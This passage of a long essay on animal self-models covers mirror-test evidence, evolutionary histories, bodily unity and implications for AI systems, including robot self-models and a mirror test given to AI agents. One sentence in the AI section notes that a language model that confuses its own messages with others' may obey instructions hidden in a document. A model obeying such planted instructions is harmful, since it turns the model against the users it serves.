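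Dung and Newen accept that they start from humans, because human consciousness is the best understood, but they would add or change dimensions as researchers learn more about other species. To compare people with dogs, they might split perception into five senses, and dogs would then probably score higher on smell. *Modelling developments in consciousness within a multidimensional framework* (2024) likewise notes that the five-dimension model could easily include more senses.

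The reply only partly succeeds, because researchers can add only the dimensions they think of. The table above has no column for social self-awareness, so it leaves out a wolf's knowledge of its place in the pack. An octopus's arms might also keep track of the animal in some way that nobody has thought to test.

#### Profiles avoid the yes-or-no question

A profile could describe an octopus's self-model in detail without settling whether it has one. Dung and Newen raise a similar problem about consciousness, criticising Birch and colleagues for not separating which animals are conscious from what their experience is like. Good evidence on one question may be poor evidence on the other. An animal that learns to tell two similar colours apart shows how finely it sees, but not whether it is conscious of what it sees. Dung and Newen therefore treat some results, such as the rubber-hand illusion,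 as strong signs of consciousness and others, such as tool use, as weak ones.

Dung (2022), in *Assessing tests of animal consciousness*, recommends giving each species a probability of being conscious and updating it as evidence comes in. In an announcement from Ruhr University Bochum (2023), Newen defends comparing behaviour for now, because so little is known about how brains produce experience, even in people.

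The question is easier for self-models because each column has its own yes-or-no answer. A chimpanzee can recognise itself in a mirror, whatever else is missing from its profile. Whether a species has a unified self-model depends on the integration column, and the question remains open for all seven species in the table because none has strong evidence there.

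## Whether self-models evolved together with intelligence

Nobody can yet determine when unified self-models evolved. Mirror self-recognition is easier to trace because researchers have given the mark test to animals from many lineages. Biologists have proposed four evolutionary histories for this ability, which differ on whether its evolution was linked to intelligence.

### Four proposed histories

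The oldest proposal is that self-recognition evolved once, in an ancestor of the great apes. Gallup, Anderson and Shillito, in *The Mirror Test*, describe great apes and monkeys as differing in kind, not degree. Monkeys failed to recognize themselves even when experimenters gave them mirrors for years, started them young, or set two mirrors at an angle so that they could not meet their own eyes. Anderson and Gallup (2011), in *Which Primates Recognize Themselves in Mirrors?*, found no compelling evidence of self-recognition in any primate except the apes, and Gallup and Anderson (2020), in *Self-Recognition in Animals*, accepted the evidence only for humans and some great apes. If self-recognition did evolve only once, in that ancestor, passes of the mirror test by other species should fail to replicate or have simpler explanations.

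Gorillas are a problem even for this history. Orangutans recognise themselves, and their lineage split off before the gorilla's, so gorillas should have inherited the ability. Gallup and colleagues mention a suggestion that gorillas do not normally develop it but can if humans rear them.

De Waal argues that self-awareness builds up in layers rather than in a single leap, and that no animal lacks it entirely. This view predicts intermediate reactions to mirrors, which some monkeys do show. From the first time they saw a mirror, female capuchins made about 38 times more eye contact with their reflection than with an unfamiliar monkey, and males about 11 times more. But the capuchins may have partly understood mirrors, which is different from having a partial self-model. The gradual view is also hard to refute unless its supporters say in advance which species should rank higher.

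In a third possible history, self-recognition evolved separately in great apes, elephants, dolphins and the crow family. Prior and colleagues similarly argued from their study of magpies that essential components of human self-recognition evolved independently in different classes of vertebrates. If large brains were responsible, these animals' small-brained relatives should fail self-recognition tests even when the tests are suited to them. This history is compatible with de Waal's, because each lineage could have evolved the ability gradually.

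Kohda and colleagues proposed the fourth in November 2025. They suggest that fish, birds and mammals inherited self-awareness from a fish that lived before the ancestors of land vertebrates split from those of most modern fish. If they are right, most failures of the mark test are false negatives, and many ordinary vertebrates should pass once researchers use marks that matter to the animals.

### Counting gains and losses

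One way to compare these histories is to count how many times the ability must have evolved or been lost in each. The simplified tree below treats reported passes as genuine. Groups at the same level under a heading share an ancestor.

- Ray-finned fish: cleaner wrasse (pass)
- Land vertebrates
  - Birds
    - Parrots (fail)
    - Songbirds
      - Crow family (pass)
      - Tits and mynas (fail)
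  - Mammals
    - Elephants (pass)
    - Other placental mammals
      - Whales and carnivores
        - Toothed whales (pass)
        - Pandas, sun bears and sea lions (fail)
      - Primates
        - New World monkeys, such as marmosets (fail)
        - Old World monkeys and apes
          - Old World monkeys, such as macaques (fail)
          - Great apes (pass)

Separate origins require five gains, one for each group that passes. A single early origin requires six changes, one gain and then a loss in each of the five groups that fail.

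Dolphins and belugas count as one origin of self-recognition because both are toothed whales and, if they have the ability, probably inherited it from the same ancestor. Mildener and colleagues' report that a beluga passed the test therefore makes self-recognition in toothed whales slightly more credible, but it does not add an independent origin. Chimpanzees and orangutans count as one origin for the same reason, as does the crow family, although most of its tested species failed.

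Several of these mirror-test passes are disputed. Excluding only magpies doesn't change the result, because house crows have also passed, but excluding the whole crow family or the wrasse does.

| Passes accepted | Separate origins | One early origin |
|---|---|---|
| All five groups | 5 gains | 1 gain, 5 losses |
| All but crows | 4 gains | 1 gain, 4 losses |
| All but wrasse | 4 gains | 1 gain, 5 losses |
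| Apes, elephants and toothed whales | 3 gains | 1 gain, 3 losses |
| Great apes only | 1 gain | The same |

Without the crows, a single loss in an early bird would replace the two losses, one in parrots and one in tits and mynas. Without the wrasse, there is no reason to place the origin in a fish, and it could be as late as the common ancestor of birds and mammals.

Separate origins need fewer changes than a single early origin in every row but the last, but at most two fewer. This small margin depends on treating gains and losses as equally likely, and complex abilities are usually easier to lose than to evolve. If a loss counts for less than 0.8 of a gain, a single early origin becomes the simpler explanation of all five passes.

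False negatives matter at least as much. Macaques used mirrors to examine themselves after training, so Old World monkeys may have the ability. If they do, a single early origin needs five changes, the same number as separate origins. If the carnivores' failures are also false negatives, a single early origin needs only four. A mixed history also needs four, with the ability evolving once in early placental mammals, disappearing in New World monkeys, and evolving separately in crows and in wrasse.

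Kohda and colleagues go much further, proposing that an animal that uses a mirror to find things has already recognised itself. They include marmosets, macaques, sea lions and grey parrots among these animals, which would remove four of the five losses. But the marmosets that had learned to use mirrors still tried to eat chocolate cream off their reflections, and Kohda and colleagues concede that mirror use and self-recognition may be separable. If they were not, even octopuses would count as recognising themselves, because they can use a mirror to find a crab.

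Face recognition in fish provides some indirect support for shared ancestry. Kohda, Sogawa and Sowersby (2024), in *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces*, list ten species from seven families whose members seem able to recognise one another by face. Two fish species, like people, have more trouble recognising upside-down faces. They argue that such a specialised ability is unlikely to have evolved repeatedly, and trace it to bony fish that lived no later than the Devonian period and perhaps as early as 450 million years ago.

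However, the same paper cites evidence that bees and wasps also perceive faces as wholes. The last common ancestor of these insects and vertebrates lived long before any of these fish, so this kind of perception probably evolved at least twice. Recognising others is also not enough to recognise oneself, since macaques know one another's faces but normally fail the mark test.

No animal evolved to use mirrors, so the mirror test must draw on abilities that evolved for other uses, such as remembering faces and keeping track of one's body. Some of these abilities could be much older than others. A lineage might start passing the test because it evolved better eyesight or more curiosity, without any change in how it represents itself.

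### What each history implies about intelligence

If only great apes recognise themselves, self-recognition and high intelligence occurred together in only one lineage. Crows and dolphins would be intelligent without recognising themselves, so intelligence would not reliably produce self-recognition.

The link between self-awareness and intelligence would be best supported if self-awareness had evolved separately in several lineages, because the same ability would have appeared repeatedly in large-brained animals. Even then, the small-brained wrasse would be an exception. If self-awareness evolved gradually, it could have grown along with intelligence, but also with social life or the demands of controlling a complicated body.

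If vertebrates inherited self-recognition from an early fish, it came before high intelligence in apes, elephants, whales and crows, so their intelligence did not produce it. Self-recognition could still have helped produce their intelligence if, as Kohda and colleagues suspect, abilities such as understanding other minds depend on self-awareness. Intelligence could also have added to the inherited ability, for example by linking an animal's memory of its own face to memories of its life. Shared ancestry of self-recognition would therefore not settle how unified self-models evolved.

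### Why octopuses matter so much

Of the intelligent animals, octopuses are the least likely to have inherited a self-model from an ancestor they share with us. According to Cadete and Longo, the last common ancestor of octopuses and people was probably a worm-like animal, which lived long before large brains existed. They also cite the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, who argued that similarities between distant relatives can teach us things that inherited similarities cannot. Two related species may share a trait only because they inherited it, but if two lineages evolved it separately, they probably faced similar problems.

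The rubber-arm illusion may reflect a self-model that evolved together with intelligence, though mice seem to experience it too. Kohda and colleagues suggest that a basic ability to register one's own movements goes back to the first animals with a central nervous system. These would include the worm-like common ancestor of octopuses and people, so both may have inherited the ability.

Even if octopuses have a unified self-model, one case cannot establish that intelligent lineages generally evolve one. Suppose a fraction *q* of intelligent lineages do. The chance that *k* independent lineages all have one is then *q* to the power *k*. The table shows the lowest *q* for which this chance is at least 5%.

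| Independent lineages, all with a unified self-model | Lowest plausible *q* |
|---|---|
| 1 (octopuses) | 5% |
| 3 (mammals, crows, octopuses) | 37% |
| 5 (if apes, elephants and whales counted separately) | 55% |

Finding unified self-models in all five lineages would still be compatible with nearly half of intelligent lineages having evolved none. A clear negative result in even one lineage would be more decisive.

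### Which animals get tested

Researchers prefer to test animals they already think are clever. According to La Nación's *Científicos detectan en belugas señales de cognición*, the beluga researchers considered the whales good candidates partly because they have large brains and live in complex groups. In Global News' *New study shows beluga whales display fascinating behaviour in front of mirror* (2026), Diana Reiss, one of those researchers, links self-recognition to a large brain relative to body size, but says scientists don't fully understand what drives it.

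Choosing animals this way can make passing seem linked to brain size when it isn't. Suppose that one species in five would pass, whatever its brain size, and that researchers test 20 large-brained species and five small-brained ones. They should expect four large-brained species and one small-brained species to pass. Large-brained species would then make up 80% of those that passed, even though brain size made no difference. Comparing pass rates would avoid this error, but it requires many more tests of small-brained species. Those tests would also have to suit animals that rely on smell or touch, or the rates would partly reflect eyesight.

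### Social life as a rival explanation

*Sociality and self-awareness in animals* proposes that social life makes self-awareness more likely. Cooperation and conflict may favour self-awareness directly, or indirectly by favouring larger brains. According to the paper, no completely solitary species has passed the mirror test. Orangutans have passed it, but they are not completely solitary. Females and young orangutans are fairly social, and males grow up in company before they live mostly alone.

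The evidence for this pattern is thin. Of the 30 non-human species or groups the paper classifies, only giant pandas, sun bears and octopuses are completely solitary. The paper rates five of the 30 as conclusively or very possibly self-aware. If those five were picked at random from the 30, there would be about a 57% chance that none of them was solitary.

Adding the 13 "uncertain" cases, such as magpies and elephants, lowers this to about 5%. But these cases include dogs and garter snakes that took scent tests, and monkeys and pigeons that were trained, while the solitary animals had no such help. The three solitary species also represent only two lineages, because pandas and sun bears are both bears.

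Social life and brain size are hard to separate because apes, elephants, dolphins and many crows have both large brains and complex social lives. Body plan is another confounding factor, since a hand or trunk makes it easier both to explore one's own body and to touch a mark. The wrasse, by contrast, is social but has an ordinary brain and no hands, while the octopus is solitary but has a large brain for an invertebrate and eight dexterous arms. If wrasse recognise themselves and octopuses fail a test designed for their senses, that would support the social explanation, but two species are too few to settle the question.

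Kohda and colleagues suggest that either a complex brain or a social life may be enough for an animal to pass the mirror test. This would explain why both orangutans and wrasse pass, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because only a solitary animal with a simple brain could contradict it by passing.

### Which species to test next

The most useful fish to test are relatives of the cleaner wrasse that do not clean other fish. If they fail the mirror test even with marks they have been shown to want to remove, the wrasse's ability probably evolved recently, along with its cleaning behavior. If they pass, and more distantly related fish such as cichlids and sticklebacks do too, the ability is probably much older.

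Kohda and colleagues also recommend testing sharks and rays, which split off before the fish in which the team places the origin of self-awareness. Manta rays have made odd, repeated movements at a mirror, but only a fair mark test could show whether they recognise themselves. If they passed, that might push the origin back even further.

Testing monitor lizards would help separate the role of intelligence from that of social life. *Sociality and self-awareness in animals* recommends them, especially the Komodo dragon, because they are intelligent but solitary. Lizards are also more closely related to birds than to mammals, so testing them would fill a large gap in the lineages studied. Since monitors track prey largely by smell, researchers should give them a scent version of the mirror test as well as the standard one.

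The crow family offers the best comparison among close relatives. Its species have similar bodies but differ in how social they are, and researchers have already given many of them the mark test. Testing all of them with the same procedure and kind of mark would show whether the more social species pass more often. Researchers could also adapt the wide-pack experiment, suggested above for chimpanzees, to these birds and compare the results across species, which would begin to trace the history of unified self-models.

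## Whether having one vulnerable body explains unity

Intelligence and social life vary between species, but almost every animal has a single body, which can go to only one place at a time and can die. If this is why animals act as wholes, we need neither large brains nor complicated societies to explain unity. The argument goes as follows:

1. An animal has several needs, and it often can't meet two of them in the same place or with the same action.
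2. All its needs depend on one body, which it can't replace.
3. So it does better if it weighs its needs, its opportunities and the state of its body together.
4. To do that, it must bring information about all of them together.
5. An animal that brings this information together has a unified self-model.

Few people would deny that an animal should weigh its needs together, but it is much less clear that the information has to be combined in one place, or that the result is a self-model. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, which depend on different facts about the body.

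### Choosing what to do next

*Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) describes a "selection triangle" of an animal's needs, the targets around it and the actions its body can take. An animal could decide each separately, but the best choice for one depends on the other two.

Suppose a deer is hungry and thirsty, with food six minutes' walk away and water three. Eating is worth 10 points to it and drinking 8, and

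value of going = value of the food or water − minutes × cost of walking per minute

| | Food | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy deer (cost 0.5) | 10 − 3 = 7 | 8 − 1.5 = 6.5 |
| Lame deer (cost 1) | 10 − 6 = 4 | 8 − 3 = 5 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why the three choices interact. The healthy deer should go for food and the lame one for water, even though they have the same needs and surroundings.

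Merker thinks vertebrates make such decisions with the midbrain simulation that Barron and Klein's argument relies on, in which feelings influence what the animal does next. He points out that all the motor neurons lie at or below the midbrain, so the forebrain can affect behaviour only through a narrow stretch of brainstem. In *The efference cascade, consciousness, and its self* (2013), he estimates that the neocortex's 20 billion neurons act through only about 100,000 motor neurons, or one for every 200,000 neocortical neurons.

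This bottleneck helps to explain how so much brain activity produces one course of action, but the deer can choose well without a unified self-model, because a sore leg could directly make it less inclined to walk. Merker writes that a first-person perspective implies neither a self-image nor self-consciousness. If he is right about the simulation, vertebrates combine a model of the body with information about their needs and surroundings. That is a substantial part of a unified self-model, but it need not include what the animal did yesterday or what it knows.

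### Keeping the body alive

The neuroscientists Antonio Damasio and Anil Seth both base the self on the regulation of the body. Damasio's "proto-self" consists of brain mechanisms that represent the body's internal states and keep them within the range needed for survival. Seth similarly traces the experience of being a self to the brain's predictions about the inside of the body, which help keep the body alive.

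An animal that regulates its body has reason to combine information about its internal states, because correcting one often disturbs another. Sweating cools the body but uses up water, and walking to find water heats it again. However, managing these conflicts requires only that the regulators affect one another. A tree's leaves also balance the carbon dioxide they take in against the water they lose, and people don't generally infer from this that the tree represents itself.

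Merker's example of breathing suggests when regulation has to involve the whole animal. Breathing is automatic and unconscious while blood gases stay within normal limits. Outside those limits, a person feels panic, because the body can no longer solve the problem internally and the person has to act on their surroundings. So regulation may explain unity mainly by adding urgent needs to the choice of what to do next.

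### Separating one's own movements from the world's

When a fish turns, the movement simultaneously shifts its view, changes the flow of water over its skin and tilts its balance organs. *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution* (Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer, 2021) argues that such effects of an animal's own actions on its senses shaped the earliest nervous systems. The paper uses the term "body-self" for the combination of movement, sensing and body shape that lets an animal sense and act as a unit, which animals can have to different degrees.

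An animal can have one vulnerable body without representing itself. Larvae of the marine worm *Platynereis* have some of their flow sensors at a point on the front of the head where their own swimming produces almost no flow. This placement probably lets the sensors detect outside currents without any circuit to subtract the larva's own movement. Fish handle a similar problem by damping the flow sensors along their bodies while they swim, and the damping can continue while they glide. A fish therefore needs more than an efference copy of its last command. It also has to allow for how its body keeps moving afterwards, which amounts to a small self-model.

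Jékely and his colleagues also describe differences that having one body can't explain. *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, has several unconnected nerve networks, each controlling particular behaviours. Swimming jellyfish behave in a more integrated way. A hydra and a jellyfish each have one vulnerable body, so the difference more likely comes from how they use their bodies.

### Heavy apes in the trees

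Daniel Povinelli and the anthropologist John Cant proposed a more specific explanation after watching orangutans in Sumatra in 1989 and 1991. As Wright describes in *The Tarzan Syndrome*, orangutans cross the treetops slowly, holding several supports at once and often stopping to try something else. They shift their weight to bend one tree towards the next. Adult males can weigh more than 80 kilograms, and a fall can kill them.

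*Arboreal Clambering and the Evolution of Self-Conception* (Povinelli and Cant, 1995) suggests that an ancestor of humans and the other great apes evolved the ability to conceive of limited aspects of itself because it clambered through trees. A monkey can jump onto the end of a branch and hold on while it bends. A heavy ape that did the same would sometimes break the branch, so it needs to account for how its own weight affects the branch. The idea builds on Piaget's view that children become aware of their actions when their habitual movements fail.

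In this account, the ancestral ape weighed at least three times as much as the heaviest tree-dwelling monkey. An animal three times as heavy bends a branch about three times as far. If the ape and the monkey had the same shape, the ape would have only about 2.1 times as much body surface, so after a fall from the same height it would land with about 1.4 times as much energy per square centimetre.

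Unlike the more general explanations, the climbing explanation predicts which animals should recognise themselves. It would explain why orangutans, which live mostly alone, recognise themselves in mirrors while more sociable monkeys usually don't. But Povinelli defended it on the grounds that only great apes and humans recognise themselves, and later results from dolphins and cleaner wrasse make that doubtful. Neither animal climbs trees, so climbing could be at most one route to self-recognition.

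Climbing animals also raise problems. De Waal thinks the climbing of some South American spider monkeys is as complex and premeditated as that of orangutans. Sun bears, like orangutans, are heavy and climb trees, but they have failed the mark test. That may be a false negative, or climbing a trunk may not pose the same problem as crossing between thin branches.

The mirror test may also be the wrong test for this hypothesis, which is about weight and not appearance. Gorillas rarely pass it, but they nearly always take their weight off the lid of a box they want to open, as one would expect if they had inherited a model of their weight from a climbing ancestor. Researchers should give the same box to small monkeys. If the monkeys did as well as the apes, a species would not need a history of dangerous climbing to take its weight into account.

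### A colony that swims as one animal

A siphonophore looks like a single long jellyfish but is a colony of attached members, called zooids, which specialise in swimming, feeding, defence or reproduction. The zooids share food through a common stem and are likely to live or die together. If a shared fate produces unity, siphonophores should be unified.

*Structure and function of the nervous system in the stem* (Norekian and Meech, 2026) examines how the siphonophore *Nanomia septata* coordinates its swimming. A colony has up to 20 swimming bells, and each apparently has its own pacemaker neurons. While the colony forages, the bells often contract at different times. When something touches the float at the front, they contract together and the colony shoots backwards. A touch on the feeding section at the other end sends it forwards.

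Two giant nerve fibres carry signals quickly along the stem, and a network of finer nerves connects them to the bells. A weak disturbance can stay local because the bells contract only above a threshold. In one experiment, no bell contracted when a stimulus produced a single nerve impulse in the stem, but the nearest bell contracted when a stimulus produced a pair.

The coordination is also imperfect. When the researchers repeatedly stimulated one bell near the middle of a colony, the response stayed local in 41 trials and spread to the other bells in 15. In four of those 15, the stimulated bell pushed backwards while the rest pushed forwards.

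Shared danger may well have favoured these fast connections. *Phylogenetics of swimming behaviour in Medusozoa* reports that giant nerve fibres evolved separately in siphonophores and in a group of ordinary jellyfish. It also describes another siphonophore, which has only two bells and escapes at up to 30 centimetres a second when both contract. But these findings don't require any part of the colony to represent the whole. *Maneuvering Performance in the Colonial Siphonophore, Nanomia bijuga* suggests that being colonial allows complex movements with simple nerve circuits. Costello (2015) filmed a single bell at the tip turning the entire swimming section in the same species (*Multi-jet propulsion organized by clonal development in a colonial siphonophore*).

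A siphonophore could be considered a single animal, since its members develop from one egg and never separate to live alone. Jékely and colleagues take a middle position, in which selfhood in such colonies is distributed between the colony and its members. If the colony is one animal, it still counts against the argument, because it has one vulnerable body and its known behaviour requires no self-model of the whole.

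### Octopuses, dolphins and insects

Octopuses have less need to choose a single action, because their arms can do different things at once. But they still can't flee and keep feeding in the same place. So if Merker's version of the argument is right, an octopus should make such choices centrally but can leave the details of each arm's movements to the arm. Researchers have found roughly this.

Arm loss is harder to interpret. An octopus can survive losing an arm and grow another, so if unity depended on how much an animal had to lose, its arms might be poorly integrated with the rest of its body. But octopuses that saw tweezers pinch a fake arm pulled back the real one, and some fled. The argument could also explain good integration, because regrowing an arm still takes resources and an animal whose body can change this much has more use for a model that keeps up with the changes. Since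 the argument fits either result, it is hard to test on octopuses.

Sleep in one half of the brain at a time is compatible with Merker's account of dolphins, because he locates the decision in the brainstem, below the two hemispheres. It is harder to reconcile with the inference from one body to one self-model. A dolphin needs to take one course at a time, but the same hemisphere doesn't have to choose it every time. The hemispheres could take turns if information about injuries passed between them, without sharing all their information about the body, let alone all their memories.

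An insect needs even less, since it can steer its whole body using only a few facts about itself. Merker contrasts insects with vertebrates, citing reports that an ant's body can survive without its brain and still perform many complex behaviours if touched in the right ways. Barron and Klein later extended his theory to insects, although Merker had used the ant as an example of decentralised control. The two views are easier to reconcile now that researchers have mapped the fly's central complex. Local circuits can work an insect's legs, but the brainless ant doesn't respond to distant things, so steering still depends on the brain.

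### Joined behaviour and a joined self-model

Having one vulnerable body therefore explains unified behaviour much better than it explains a unified self-model. *A Philosophical Perspective on the Relation between Cortical Midline Structures* makes a similar distinction in people between implicitly telling the effects of one's own actions apart from other signals and explicitly representing oneself.

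Conjoined twins are the clearest evidence that a shared fate isn't sufficient for a unified self-model. Twins who share most of a body can go to only one place at a time, and an injury to one may kill both, but they are two people with separate memories and knowledge. They have to coordinate their movements, which they can do without merging into one self.

It is harder to say whether a vulnerable body is necessary, because every animal has one and only an artificial system could lack it. The walking robot described at the start gives a partial answer. It modelled its whole body even though its survival was not at stake, so a system doesn't have to be able to die to model its own body. The robot did still need a body to move.

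Apes, wrasse and hydras all have one vulnerable body, so having one can't explain why they differ, even in how unified their behaviour is. It might explain a minimum of unity that nearly all mobile animals have, while intelligence or social life might account for any unity beyond that. Explaining the differences requires a factor that varies between species, such as how dangerous a mistake is, how many actions the body allows, or how often the body changes.

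### Evidence that would favour the body

The best evidence would come from related species with similar brains and social lives but different bodily demands. Experimenters could fit climbing animals with a harmless weighted vest, then let each choose between a short route along a thin branch and a longer one along a thick branch. An animal that takes its weight into account should switch to the thick branch before the thin one bends. If heavier species switched more readily than lighter ones, that would favour Povinelli and Cant's explanation.

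To test for unity, the experimenters could also measure how far from shelter the animals feed. A loaded animal can't flee as fast, so if it uses the same information to choose branches and feeding spots, it should feed closer to shelter from the first day. Tiredness might also keep animals close, so the experimenters should include tired animals that carry no extra weight. These should also stay close to shelter but have no reason to avoid the thin branch.

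The rival explanations predict different results. If intelligence matters most, species with larger brains should do better whatever they weigh. The philosopher Walter Veit argues that social demands predict self-awareness, which implies that sociable species should have the advantage. Sun bears would be a good test of that idea because they are heavy climbers that live alone. If they adjusted both their route and their feeding distance at once, while lighter, more sociable climbers with similar brains did not, the demands of a heavy body would explain the result better than social life would.

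## What the animal evidence implies for AI systems

The animal record might seem to predict that AI systems will come to model themselves as they become more capable. Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Capable animals model themselves.
2. They do so because hard tasks require it.
3. Capable AI systems face similar tasks.
4. So training will favour AI systems that model themselves.

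The conclusion is about capability pressure, the supposed tendency of natural selection or training to favour systems that model themselves when tasks are harder.

### What the animals support

The first premise is true if any self-representation counts, since all five intelligent lineages include animals that have passed at least one test of it. But there is no strong evidence that any species' self-representations are joined. The animal evidence therefore gives no reason to expect a *unified* self-model in an AI system.

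The second premise has less support. Wrasse seem to remember their own faces and flies learn how far they can reach, though neither animal is especially intelligent. A defender could reply that controlling a body is also a hard task, as it is in robotics. But if every animal that moves faces hard tasks, the premise no longer gives a reason to expect self-models to grow with intelligence.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) formalizes the premise by proving that an agent that does nearly as well as possible on certain families of prediction tasks must have the internal structure those tasks test for. The paper predicts that capable AI systems will develop unified predictive representations. However, the proof covers only what the tasks test, so it implies a self-model only if success depends on facts about the agent. *General agents contain world models* (2025) similarly argues that flexible,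 goal-directed agents must learn models of their environment. Such a model can leave out the agent itself. For example, a chess program can predict the position after each move without representing how well it plays.

### Which demands carry over

Whether AI systems face similar tasks depends on which demand we consider.

| Demand on an animal | Whether an AI system faces it |
|---|---|
| Predicting the effects of its actions | Yes, if it acts over many steps, as a robot or a coding agent does |
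| Tracking what it knows | Yes, if mistakes cost more than checking |
| Remembering what it did | Yes, in long tasks, though a written record may be enough |
| Guarding the boundary of its body | Partly for a robot, hardly at all for a language model |
| Joining these kinds of information | Only if a decision depends on several of them at once |

Suppose an assistant earns 1 point for a right answer and can give up 0.3 points to look the answer up, which always gives the right answer. Half the questions are easy for it (95% right from memory) and half are hard (40% right).

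| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always answer from memory | (0.95 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.675 |
| Always look it up | 1 − 0.3 = 0.70 |
| Look up only the hard ones | (0.95 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.825 |

The numbers are invented, but they show that training on such a task would favour a system that can tell which questions it is likely to get wrong. The advantage disappears if looking things up carries no penalty. The system can gain this advantage without representing anything else about itself.

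An octopus that sees tweezers pinch what it believes is its own arm has good reason to pull back. A language model has no skin to protect, and its developers can restart it from a saved file. But it has a different boundary, between its own messages and everyone else's, and a model that confuses the two may obey instructions hidden in a document.

### How AI systems differ from animals

Natural selection favours traits that help an animal survive and reproduce, which usually means feeding, fleeing and recovering from injury with the same body. An AI system is instead trained to score well on tasks its developers chose. If a self-model would help only outside those tasks, training could produce it only as a by-product of something else.

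An animal's knowledge, past and body all belong to one individual, but developers run many copies of a language model at once. The copies share what the model learned in training, but each has its own conversation. "I am bad at long multiplication" may be true of every copy, and "I deleted that file" of only one. A self-model that combined these facts would also have to track which copies each one applies to, a problem no animal has.

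Language models also learn to talk about themselves from human text. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that their training data include demonstrations of introspection, which a model can imitate without introspecting. A chimpanzee that touches a mark on its brow in the mirror test did not learn to do so from human text. A model's statement about itself is therefore weak evidence unless an experiment shows that the statement depends on the fact it describes.

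### Whether a living body is needed

Most AI systems have no single body at risk, and Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He challenges the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness. He considers conscious AI unlikely on current trajectories, but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

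Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks Seth is probably wrong to rely so much on prediction. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, imagines two systems that match in learning, language, self-representation and cooperation, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who says only one is conscious.

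Another reply is that a task can supply the same constraint as a living body. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) reviews artificial agents that must keep internal quantities, such as energy, close to set values. Some go straight to food when their energy is low and explore when it isn't. In *Exploration Through Introspection*, Petrowski and Gašić (2026) built agents that infer their own simulated "pain" from what they observe. In a simple grid world, these agents learned significantly better than standard ones.

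The reply works for self-models, because an agent with a low energy reading has the same reason as a hungry animal to take its own state into account, even if the agent can be restarted. The reply doesn't refute Seth, whose claim is about consciousness.

### Robots that learn about their bodies

Hod Lipson, who helped build the limping robot described at the start, has since looked for self-models that nobody designed. *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* (Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson, 2026) describes a simulated four-legged robot trained to walk, then turn on the spot, then hop, repeating the sequence for 50 cycles. Other robots practised a single behaviour for just as long. The researchers gave the robots' neural networks identical inputs and grouped the artificial neurons that tended to be active together.

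In the robots with varied training, the largest group of neurons changed about 17 percentage points less between behaviours, on average, than the other neurons did. This division was much weaker in robots that only walked. Freezing the stable group while a robot learned a new behaviour did slightly less harm than freezing an equal number of other neurons, and scrambling it did more harm. The team found the same pattern of stability in a six-legged robot and a robot arm.

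The stable group that Jhunjhunwala and colleagues call a "self" could instead represent how the world responds to a push. They call it a "self" because the robot is "the only commonality to every task", but the floor, friction and gravity also stayed the same. Researchers could test this by lengthening the legs of some trained robots and making the floor slippery for others. If the group represents the body, it should change more in the robots with longer legs.

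For now, the experiment is suggestive evidence of a body model, but not of a unified self-model. It also suggests a change to the second premise, because the robots developed the stable group when they had varied tasks, not harder ones.

Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, took the opposite approach and designed the self-model. Their system learns a robot's shape and the positions of its joints from camera images, joint readings and a few measurements of where the end of the arm is. On a real six-jointed arm, it predicted the position of the end with a median error of 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 for a calibrated model based on the arm's nominal dimensions. However, it did not reach targets more accurately. On the 12 targets that both models could attempt, its median error without feedback was 6.0 millimetres, compared with 4.8 for the nominal model.

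This is a self-model, since the robot uses it to control its arm and it links the arm's appearance to its movement. But it covers only the body, and its designers specified how the joints connect, so it doesn't show that training would produce such a model on its own. A comparison in simulation is also relevant to mirror tests, because it shows that a system can represent its body's appearance quite well and still be wrong about where its body is. Two models of the same arm produced images of similar quality, but one misjudged the hand's position by an average of 34 millimetres and the other by 2.5.

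### Networks that predict their own activity

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify images or text and, at the same time, to predict the activity of some of their own neurons. Training minimised

total error = *a* × classification error + *b* × self-prediction error

where *a* and *b* set how much each task counts. Networks that had to predict themselves became simpler by two measures, apparently because a simple network is easier to predict. They did not become more accurate at recognising handwritten digits, and the smallest ones failed to learn the digits properly when self-prediction counted for too much.

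These networks did not have self-models in the sense used here, because nothing used the predictions to guide behaviour. The researchers removed the self-predicting outputs before measuring the networks' complexity. They also trained the networks directly on self-prediction, so the result is not evidence that ordinary tasks favour it.

The network in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) learns to predict how changing its own structure would affect its behavior, which could be useful to a system that repairs or modifies itself. The very small network in *From Prediction to Self* (2026), which acts and senses its own movements, kept a representation of itself only when that representation was causally useful. This result supports a modest form of capability pressure, in which a system models the facts about itself that are useful for its task.

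### Mirror tests for AI agents

In *MIRROR on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI models that process both images and text. Each model controlled a body in a simulated room but could not see that body's colour directly. It had to find an unlabelled mirror, work out its body's colour and go to the cube that matched. One control condition had no mirror, and in another the instructions gave the model the wrong colour. The table shows how often four of the models chose the right cube.

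| Model | Mirror | No mirror | Mirror and false description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 52% | 14% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 71% | 14% | 43% |
| GPT 5.1 | 52% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 38% | 38% |

Claude had the highest score with a mirror, but the mirror made the biggest difference to Qwen's score (57 percentage points, against 38 for Claude). The no-mirror control changes how these scores should be interpreted, as it did for the gorillas that touched their brows with or without a mirror. Claude's answers still named a colour for its body in every trial without a mirror, so fluent self-description is evidently a poor guide to what a model has detected.

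The better-performing models probably used the mirror to learn a fact about their simulated bodies and then acted on it. That is a temporary self-model containing one fact. It links a reflection to a choice of where to go, but not to any information the model has about its own knowledge or past.

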